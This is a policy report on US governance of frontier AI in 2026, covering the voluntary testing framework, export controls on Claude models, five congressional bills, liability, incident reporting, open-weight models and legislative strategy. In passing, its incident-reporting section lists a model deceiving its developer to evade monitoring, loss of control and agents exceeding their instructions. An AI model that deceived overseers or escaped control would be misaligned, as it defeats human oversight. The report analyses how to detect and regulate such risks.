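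He also argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws may make a developer more careful, but a lawsuit usually starts after someone has been hurt. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, might be able to act sooner. It can act against deceptive practices, and a company that publicly signed the accord and then ignored it might be deceiving its customers. That theory would need testing in court.

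### Whether a release now needs government approval

The order disclaims licensing, but several observers think the country already has it in practice. Conner called the framework "de facto" licensing in October. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, says in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does.

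The best evidence for their view is the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market in June. The Commerce Department's directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

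The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were dictating which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of CNBC's story. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that in the autumn Michael said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

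These events don't amount to a licensing system, in which a developer must wait for approval before releasing a model. In 2026 officials could say no, and a prudent developer of a closed model would consult them first, but nothing required it to wait for an answer. Developers of downloadable models seem to face even less pressure, because the framework apparently leaves them out. The largest companies may now feel they need approval before release, but the law doesn't require it.

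The government's legal authority is also narrow. The June order and the accord give officials no power to block a release, and a request like the one to OpenAI isn't binding. The government instead used export-control law, which concerns foreigners' access to technology. Its directive worked as a complete ban only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners. A developer that could verify nationality could obey the same directive and keep serving Americans, including any who were planning an attack.

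Informal pressure may also fail in court. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label, which had followed a dispute about autonomous weapons and surveillance. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that one court permanently struck down a central part of the government's action on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court let a second designation stand. Those cases weren't about export controls, but they show that a developer that sues can sometimes win.

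### The argument over voluntary testing

Speed is the best reason to rely on voluntary access. The administration took nine weeks to go from an order to a framework that the main companies accepted. A statute would have to pass Congress, and an agency would then have to write rules. S. 3741, which covers DNA screening, would allow a year for the rules alone, even though DNA screening is a much older and better understood subject than access to new AI models.

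Supporters of voluntary access also cite the government's expertise. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, OpenAI argued that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, secure computers and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. But he wants those reviews to be mandatory. Government experts could test models under either a voluntary or a mandatory system, so their expertise is a reason for government testing but not for making it voluntary.

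Voluntary access is also useful because it lets the NSA raise or lower its threshold as models improve without asking Congress, but a statute could give the agency the same flexibility.

A better argument for voluntary access is that an engineer may speak more freely about a worrying result if it can't trigger a penalty. That would help create the "candid and comprehensive" conversations that Clayton wants between companies and the government. The benefit is real, but Michael's threat undermines it, because a company that expects export controls after a bad result has a reason to keep quiet.

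A developer can still decline to give access. Few large developers are likely to refuse outright, since several sell to the government and saw what happened to Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies. The pressure to cooperate is weakest on companies with no federal business. It may also fail when it is needed most, if a developer suspects that its new model is dangerous and a rival is about to release a similar one.

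The results also stay private. Officials may learn that a model helps novices with a dangerous task, while the public, other developers and most of Congress see only the company's system card. A member who hears only that the government tested a model can't tell whether it passed.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. The developer may fix the problem, release the model anyway or wait to see whether anyone objects. Because no published rule links test results to government action, officials may do nothing about a model that fails and impose controls on one that passes. Critics who call the system toothless and critics who call it licensing can therefore both be partly right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, expects the "behind-closed-doors" approach to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's.

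Thirty days is also too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in 2025, though it is long enough for written tests, expert red-teaming and attacks on a copy of a computer network. The review can therefore find warning signs of biological uplift but can't measure that uplift by testing people in a laboratory.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued against self-certification at a hearing on AI and telecommunications in late July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. She complained to Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, that some people wanted companies to certify themselves so that everyone could "go fast". He replied that the danger was "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime" and that the country does not accept paperwork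 as the answer to massive safety concerns in any other field. EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reproduces her office's account.

Ramzanali wanted the government's biologists, nuclear weapons experts and national laboratories to test models before release. He also wanted critical infrastructure hardened and each threat's supply chain examined separately, which fits the evidence on DNA screening.

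Their exchange conflated two arrangements. Under self-certification, a company evaluates its own model, while under the June order the government evaluates it if the company agrees. The second is clearly better because the government has no product to sell, but it shares the weakness that the company decides whether the evaluation happens.

Not all the companies defend voluntary testing. In March 2025 Anthropic told the administration that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. Google asked instead for voluntary evaluations led by the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. After the June export controls, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

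Anthropic had just lost two products to an order with none of those qualities, so it had a commercial reason to want a predictable process. OpenAI may also have had political reasons for supporting federal testing. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's blueprint came out in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Still, OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISI, and a company that wanted only the appearance of testing would have little reason to use its political capital to strengthen the examiner.

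### What an aide should ask

To judge the arrangement, an aide needs to find out whether the tests have changed any decisions, rather than how many companies have joined. Most of the questions below are for the NSA, CAISI and the Force, and some of the answers will be classified. February is a good time to ask, because the accord's deadlines will have passed and the Force's report should be due.

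- Which major models have American developers released since 4 August, and which of them did the government test first? A list of the untested ones matters more than the total.
- How many days did the testers have with each model, and did they have the version that customers later received?
- Who tested for help with biological and chemical weapons, given that the order covers only hacking? Did they also test with the safeguards off?
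- What did the government find that the developer had missed or left out of its system card? If the answer is nothing after several models, either the companies' tests are very good or the government's are too weak.
- Did any developer delay, limit or alter a release because of a result? Did any release a model over the testers' objections?
- If a developer refused to delay a dangerous model next week, which official would act, under which law, and how quickly? An agency that can't answer in writing is probably relying on the developer's goodwill.
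- Has CAISI finished reports that it hasn't published, and who decided to hold them back?
- Which of the six signatories had hired an auditor by 31 December, and will each auditor give Congress the same report that it gives the board?

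## Writing mandatory review, release bans and liability into law

Members of Congress who don't want to rely on voluntary testing can try to make it compulsory. As of early December 2026, five proposals in Congress would do so in some form, and they differ most in what happens after a bad result. A mandatory review only requires the developer to let someone examine a model. A release ban lets officials block a model they judge dangerous, and a licensing system requires their approval before any covered model is released. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it occurs.

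An earlier Senate bill, dated 19 December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill expired two weeks later when that Congress ended.

### The five proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. It would set up a classified testing programme in the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would have to take part and hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request.

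The bill covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would bar developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the testing program and supply what the department requests, but it wouldn't require the tests to finish first or the model to pass them. The article reported a stricter rule, that developers would have to submit models for testing before they reach the market.

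Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would check whether the model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, whereas the president's voluntary framework considers only hacking ability.

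Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The act would require large developers to publish safety plans. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license private "independent verification organisations" to judge whether the very largest developers control their risks adequately. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

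Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system. Schiff explained his reasons in October, saying that companies have "too much profit motive" to police themselves and that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind the others (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

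The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The sponsors have published the bill as a discussion draft for comment before introducing it. Hashim and colleagues welcomed all three of the newest proposals but consider SAFE stronger than MONITOR or the revised FRONTIER Act.

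The table compares the five bills. The FRONTIER column follows the July version, including the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), except where a change is known. A dash marks a point that an aide should check in the bill's text.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training above 10²⁶ calculations | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Training above 10²⁶ calculations; main duties fall on large developers | Advanced models | Frontier models |
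| Attack risks named | Weaponisation by foreign adversaries, terrorist groups or other adversaries of the government; threats to critical infrastructure | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage could result | — | — |
| Who tests | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | NSA | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
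| When | No deadline; the developer must be taking part before release | Before release, within 30 days, or 60 if extended | Yearly audits of compliance with the safety plan | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| Who can block release | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The government, for dangerous models | The regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary |
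| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | — | Up to $1 million per violation per day | — | — |
| Liability to victims | None added | — | — | — | For a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Incident reporting | No duty | — | Critical safety incidents | — | — |
| Start date | Testing programme within 90 days | — | Rules within 180 days, safety plans within a year | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
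| Sponsors and status | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D); in Senate Commerce Committee | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R); in House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees | Trahan (D) for the revision; July version, with Obernolte (R), in House Energy and Commerce and Science committees | Schiff (D); introduced | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R); discussion draft |

A sixth proposal may come from Majority Leader John Thune, who has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

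### Which attacks the definitions leave out

GAO's bombing scenario would fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The July text defines catastrophic risk partly by a list of weapon types that doesn't include conventional explosives. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act doesn't mention them either. The omission is defensible, because bomb-making instructions existed long before chatbots. But a member who supports either bill because of GAO's report may find that it leaves out half of what GAO tested.

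FRONTIER also excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This builds the idea of uplift into the law, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines public facts scattered across forty papers into a workable plan that isn't itself public. GAO reported a similar combination of familiar details and a saving of weeks or months. Congress could settle the point by stating that the exclusion doesn't apply when a model greatly reduces the time or skill an attacker needs.

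The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not list weapons, but it describes the attackers as adversaries of the United States government. That description covers a terrorist group but might not cover a man who wants to poison his neighbours, and the Energy Department could reasonably decide that testing whether an AI system would help him is outside its remit.

### One dangerous model under three bills

Suppose that each bill became law on 1 July 2027 and that the agencies met their deadlines. A developer finishes a model in February 2028 and plans to release it on 1 April. Government biologists test the model and find that it reliably guides a beginner through a step towards making a pathogen. Earlier models got that step wrong. The model gives this help even with its ordinary safeguards on.

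Under the American AI Security Act, if the NSA begins its review on 1 March, for example, it has until 31 March to finish. If it finishes on 20 March and recommends better filters, the developer generally has to install them before release, even if that takes until June.

The NSA could instead extend the review to 30 April. If the review isn't finished by then, the developer may release the model on 1 May, even though the biologists have already seen what it can do. An examiner who is still unsure in late April should therefore send the developer recommendations based on the evidence so far.

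Even 60 days would barely be enough for a trial like the eight-week one with novices, so the NSA would have to rely on faster tests or work CAISI had begun earlier.

A deadline protects developers from an agency that blocks a product by doing nothing, whether for lack of staff or out of hostility. But it also makes the safeguard depend on the agency's budget. Khan makes this argument about a framework with a similar deadline, under which the review binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to finish it. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, by contrast, a delay normally keeps the model off the market until it is approved. Congress could compromise by allowing release at the deadline only if the testers have found no serious danger by then.

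Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department's programme has existed since the end of September 2027, and the developer hands over the model's weights. The department confirms the biologists' finding, gives the developer a formal report and recommends ways to contain the danger. The developer can still release the model on 1 April without following any of the recommendations.

If the developer had refused to hand over the weights and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $30 million for April alone. The bill would therefore punish a developer for hiding a dangerous model but not for selling one. Its stated purpose is to collect evidence for Congress, and the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days of enactment, in June 2028. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

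**SAFE AI Act.** Most of the draft's measures take effect on 1 January 2029, 18 months after enactment. On 1 April 2028, SAFE does not yet require the developer to let government evaluators test the model, and none of its federal standards apply. The Commerce Secretary can already issue an emergency order to halt the model, but without evaluators inside the company he may not know that he needs to. He would have to learn of the biologists' finding from a voluntary test, the system card or an employee, and then decide whether a laboratory result with no known attacker is an emergency.

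If the developer finished the same model a year later, in February 2029, government evaluators would test it against federal standards before even the company's own staff could use it. The Secretary could block it without declaring an emergency.

Hashim and colleagues call the eighteen-month delay the draft's biggest problem. A developer could release several new models in that time. But the government couldn't hire embedded evaluators and write sound standards in a few weeks, especially on CAISI's current budget. Some duties need no such preparation. For example, companies already have their test results and could start sending them to the Commerce Department a month after enactment, so the Secretary would know when to use his emergency power.

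### Government or private testers

Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons that no private organisation should have, and developers don't pay their salaries. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a private assessment industry, which doesn't exist yet.

But a government examiner answers to the president, who may favour some companies and dislike others. In 2026 the administration stopped one developer's models while CAISI, the civilian agency with the relevant experts, lost two directors. If Congress relies on a single agency and that agency loses its staff or independence, no other body will catch its mistakes.

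Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the private verification model, prefers competing verifiers because they can improve their methods faster than an agency can rewrite a rule. But competition could also push verifiers to be lenient, since a developer can choose the one most likely to approve its plan. To prevent this, the July FRONTIER text requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

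That threat works best for failures that happen often. A careless restaurant inspector is soon caught because people fall ill. A verifier that approves a model with a small chance of helping to cause a pandemic could keep a clean record for decades. To catch careless verifiers early, the regulator would need to test some approved models itself.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework that uses both kinds of tester. NIST would write the standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Using both costs more but suits different kinds of attack. Private firms already test computer security well, but the government alone should probably handle questions about pathogens and nuclear material.

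### Fixed standards or judgement case by case

SAFE would require models to meet standards the government sets in advance. The test in the July FRONTIER text is instead whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Weighing a model's benefits against its risks depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose a model would save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 10 lives a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 100 lives a year, and the model fails. No test available today could tell those two probabilities apart, because they depend on how many people will attempt an attack. A developer and its critics could each submit a careful calculation and reach opposite results.

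A fixed standard avoids that argument. It might require a model's safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, or ban release if the model raises beginners' success at a harmless laboratory task by more than a stated amount. Developers would know the rule in advance, and a judge could check whether an official had applied it fairly.

But the standard can become outdated or too easy. If the law had banned models that outscored experts on a written virology test, it would now prohibit most leading models, even if they help novices little in a laboratory. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, objects to writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place" for this reason.

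Congress can write the goal into the statute and leave the measurements to rules that an agency revises. SAFE takes roughly this approach, and FRONTIER's safety-plan rules would need yearly review. The agency still needs discretion to act on a danger the standard missed. To limit favouritism, Congress could require it to publish its reasons within a few weeks, with the dangerous details removed.

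### Testing before internal use

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't restrict a developer's own use of a model, because it defines deployment as providing access to the model outside the developer's custody. SAFE would require tests before internal use as well.

A test before release is usually enough to guard against misuse by customers, who have no access to the model until then. Theft of the weights, misuse by an employee, and agents exceeding their instructions can all happen before release, so guarding against them requires an earlier test. The Hugging Face intrusion involved an unreleased model, so a review that began just before release would have come too late.

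Requiring review before internal use would delay research. Developers make many versions of a model and discard most of them. If a company put 20 versions a year into internal use and each needed a 30-day review, reviewing them one at a time would take 600 days. Evaluators who already work inside the company could test versions as they appear, which makes SAFE's approach more practical than sending each one to an outside agency. Congress could also limit early review to versions that are clearly more capable than the last one tested, or that can reach the internet.

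The July FRONTIER text leaves more to the company. A developer has to explain in its safety plan how it decides whether to use a model internally, and an auditor later checks whether the developer followed the plan.

### Liability for a customer's attack

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this liability would cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network on its own. It doesn't clearly cover a customer who uses a chatbot's advice to poison the hospital's patients, because the attack is the customer's action. The bill Hawley plans with Chris Murphy has a similar focus and would include civil and criminal penalties.

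California's legislature also tried to cover misuse with SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models "caused or materially enabled" critical harms, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the main state bills that followed left out such liability.

Supporters of liability argue that a developer knows its own product better than any examiner, and that having to pay for harm gives it a reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought to test for. Courts can also act without a new agency. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths tied to an AI-related cyber incident, LaCasse reported. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Proving that would require expert evidence about the company's private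 tests.

Someone suing over a customer's attack would still have to show that it would have failed without the model. In the invented laboratory case at the beginning of this report, 4 people in 100 succeeded without a chatbot and 10 in 100 with one. Of every 10 who succeed with it, 4 would probably have succeeded anyway, so there is a 60% chance that any one of them needed the chatbot. That would meet the usual civil test of "more likely than not". If the chatbot multiplied the success rate by only 1.4, the central estimate from the 2025 trial, the chance would be 1 − 1 ÷ 1.4, or 29%, and the victim would lose without better evidence. Chat logs could provide that evidence, so a liability law should also require developers to keep the relevant records.

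A developer also can't pay more than it has. Suppose an attack kills 1,000 people, courts award $10 million for each death, and the developer has $2 billion. It owes $10 billion but can pay only a fifth of that. Before the attack, its owners had a financial reason to prevent only $2 billion of that loss. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer would sell a policy that large. Otherwise, liability works better for small and medium harms than for the mass-casualty attacks that lawmakers fear most, which is an argument for requiring review as well.

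Opponents add that a developer should not be liable for a criminal's choice, just as a toolmaker usually is not when someone misuses an ordinary tool. They also expect developers who fear lawsuits to make their models refuse more legitimate questions from nurses and vaccine researchers. Congress could answer much of this with a narrower rule that holds a developer liable only if it knew of a specific dangerous capability and released the model without reasonable safeguards. A victim would then have to prove what the company knew, but a mandatory review would already have put that knowledge on record.

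Developers may ask in return for a safe harbour, a promise that a company can't be sued if it passes its review. This would reward cooperation, but it would also remove the reason to fix dangers the reviewers missed. Khan treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop for the other duties. Instead of a safe harbour, Congress could let a passed review count in a developer's favour without deciding the case.

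### Reporting incidents and near misses

The July FRONTIER text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft or tampering
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a much greater risk

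The list doesn't include failed attempts to misuse a model. Google would not have had to report the person who asked Gemini for a guide to weaponised biological agents, and none of Anthropic's five biological cases would clearly have qualified. Attacks like these may happen only once in a generation, so most of the evidence a regulator gets will come from near misses. It would be useful to also require companies to report any account they close after finding evidence that the user intended to kill people. Requiring a report for every blocked question would make those cases hard to find among questions from curious students.

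Cantwell's framework comes closer to covering GAO's covert results, because it would require companies to report failures of critical safeguards. The results could have counted as such failures if the companies had noticed them.

Exceptions for testing also need care. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require incident reports within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased model,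 so the bill might not cover it. Ending the exception as soon as an agent reaches an outside system would solve this.

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that FRONTIER's confidential reporting channel accepts submissions from the public, but the July text doesn't protect whistleblowers, so an employee could lose her job for reporting a hidden incident.

### Models that anyone can download

Once someone publishes a model's weights, a government order can stop new downloads from the original site but can't recall existing copies. In the American AI Security Act example, a developer that published the weights on 1 May, after the NSA missed its deadline, could not undo the release. The argument for allowing release when a review is late is therefore much weaker for downloadable models, and Congress could exclude them from that rule.

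The Hawley–Blumenthal bill explicitly counts an open-source release as deployment. The July FRONTIER text lists publishing an existing model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That requirement is sensible. Testers should examine the model without its safeguards and after a skilled person has retrained it, because an attacker can remove the safeguards and retrain the model too.

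Each bill handles smaller developers awkwardly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a developer as anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered model for use in commerce, among others. A start-up that downloads such a model and adapts it for hospitals could have to join the Energy Department's programme or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. FRONTIER avoids this by requiring only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety plan. However, a small laboratory that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download would be exempt from that requirement.

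The computing threshold may miss more models over time, as more efficient training lets developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If training became ten times more efficient, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ and fall outside both bills. The July FRONTIER text lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. A threshold based on test results would track the danger better, but a model would have to be tested before anyone knew whether the law covered it. A law could use computing power to decide which models get a quick test, and the test results to decide which need a full review.

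Supporters of open release have good arguments. Outside researchers can study a downloadable model closely, a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and small firms can build on it without depending on a competitor. A ban would also achieve little if an equally capable foreign model were already available. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese downloadable models from government devices, but it would not stop an attacker from running one on his own computer.

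The availability of foreign models matters less when the American model is clearly more capable. If no other downloadable model can guide a beginner through the dangerous step, publishing the weights gives attackers help they didn't have before. The reviewer should compare the model with the best one already available to download, not only with information on the internet. Where the difference is large, a delay until vaccines, screening or software patches are in place would be easier to justify than a permanent ban.

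### What the companies have said

Anthropic has given the most detailed answer by circulating its own bill, which its spokesperson described as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the underlying framework applies only to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

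Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. The developer could pay them, but the payment could not depend on their findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

The government could then stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. The list omits chemical weapons, although Claude had given some help towards them in Anthropic's own tests. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to CNA.

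In the hypothetical case of the biological model, the department would struggle to prove that an attack was imminent from a laboratory result alone. FRONTIER's July wording is easier to meet because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk. A lawyer could argue that a model already on sale creates a present risk even if nobody knows of a plot. Fathom supports FRONTIER but still wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

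In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the newsletter writer thezvi accuses Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. He quotes a milder critic, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who finds the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock acknowledges that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse both powers. He prefers Anthropic's provisions on auditors, who would work continuously and have better access to information.

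Anthropic's wish for a judge is easy to understand after the export controls in June, and the protection would also cover its rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which sells no models, also wants the government to go through the courts. The ARI blueprint would let the government seek orders to halt development and internal use as well as release. A judge is a reasonable check if she can act within a day and the test is serious rather than imminent danger. Congress could also let the Commerce Secretary halt a model for a few days while the court decides.

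OpenAI openly advocated licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Of the five proposals, MONITOR comes closest to that position, and a committee could ask Sam Altman whether he still holds it. Hashim and colleagues reported that in the week Schiff introduced the bill, Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Their statement supports standards in general but doesn't endorse any of the five proposals.

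Google said in 2025 that it preferred voluntary evaluations, a position that conflicts with all five. Broadband Breakfast noted that the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the July FRONTIER Act did not include the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. A committee can get firmer answers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI by sending each company the bill text and asking which clauses it would accept, which it would change and what wording it wants instead.

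## Getting a bill through Congress

None of the five proposals has reached the floor of either chamber. To become law, a bill has to get past at least one committee chair in each chamber, receive floor time and win 60 votes in the Senate. Then the president must accept it, or Congress must override his veto.

### From introduction to signature

In the House, the Speaker sends a new bill to every committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and each extra committee adds a chair who can block the bill by not taking it up. The July FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act each went to two committees. A sponsor can reduce the number of committees by drafting narrowly, for example by not creating new crimes, which would send the bill to the Judiciary Committee.

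The Senate usually sends a bill to a single committee, which gives that committee's chair more power over it. The Senate Commerce Committee has had the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since September 2025 and the DNA-screening bill, S. 3741, since January. Screening has broad support, but Hopkins lists congressional gridlock among the main obstacles to it.

The House can pass a bill by a simple majority once its leaders schedule a vote. The Senate can pass one without a vote if no senator objects, but Chuck Grassley tried that with his whistleblower bill in September and failed. If a senator objects, 60 senators must agree to end debate. The Senate has to wait a day before voting to end debate and can debate for up to 30 more hours afterward. Opponents can force it to repeat these steps, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. A contested AI bill could therefore take a week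 or more of floor time that Chuck Schumer, who sets the Senate's schedule from January, may want for spending bills.

Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If Congress has adjourned by then, an unsigned bill dies, which is a risk for any bill passed in late December.

The table shows how many votes a bill would need in the new Congress if every member voted. The Democratic totals come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

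| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting, so absences lower the number of votes needed. The bill's sponsors need another Republican vote for each Democrat who opposes it as too weak or too strong.

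### The annual defence bill

Sponsors often try to avoid most of these steps by attaching their text to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Defense Department. Congress has passed one every year for the last half century. Members who would not give an AI bill a week of floor time will vote for a defense bill that contains some AI provisions, and a president who dislikes those provisions would have to veto the whole bill to stop them.

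Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that President Trump "is going to have to sign" almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran. That is a little too confident, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within ten days. The Senate vote was 81–13, and 63 votes would have been enough.

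The latest defence bill to become law passed by 312–112 and 77–20, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 37 sections on AI in it. Among other things, the law:

- creates a committee of senior defence officials to study future AI
- orders security standards for the AI that the department buys, which will bind its contractors
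- has the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states
- bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, from government use

Lawfare, which covers national security law, describes the first three, and the ban comes from the Institute for Law & AI. AIP reported that the bill included the BIOSECURE Act, which stops federal agencies from giving contracts or grants to biotechnology companies from hostile nations.

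These provisions mostly govern what the government buys and how it protects itself. A ban on contracts with Chinese laboratories does not stop an American from ordering dangerous DNA with his own money. Congress has used the defence bill to pass AI law many times, but has not yet used it to require developers to test models before release or DNA suppliers to screen orders.

The bill for the 2027 fiscal year has had more trouble passing. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216–212, Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier. House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter-identification bill, which the Senate did not have the votes to pass. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)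 called the bill's future uncertain and said very little time was left to finish it.

By early December, negotiators had nevertheless agreed to add three measures on China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. One measure would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A version circulated in November would have made the ban permanent.

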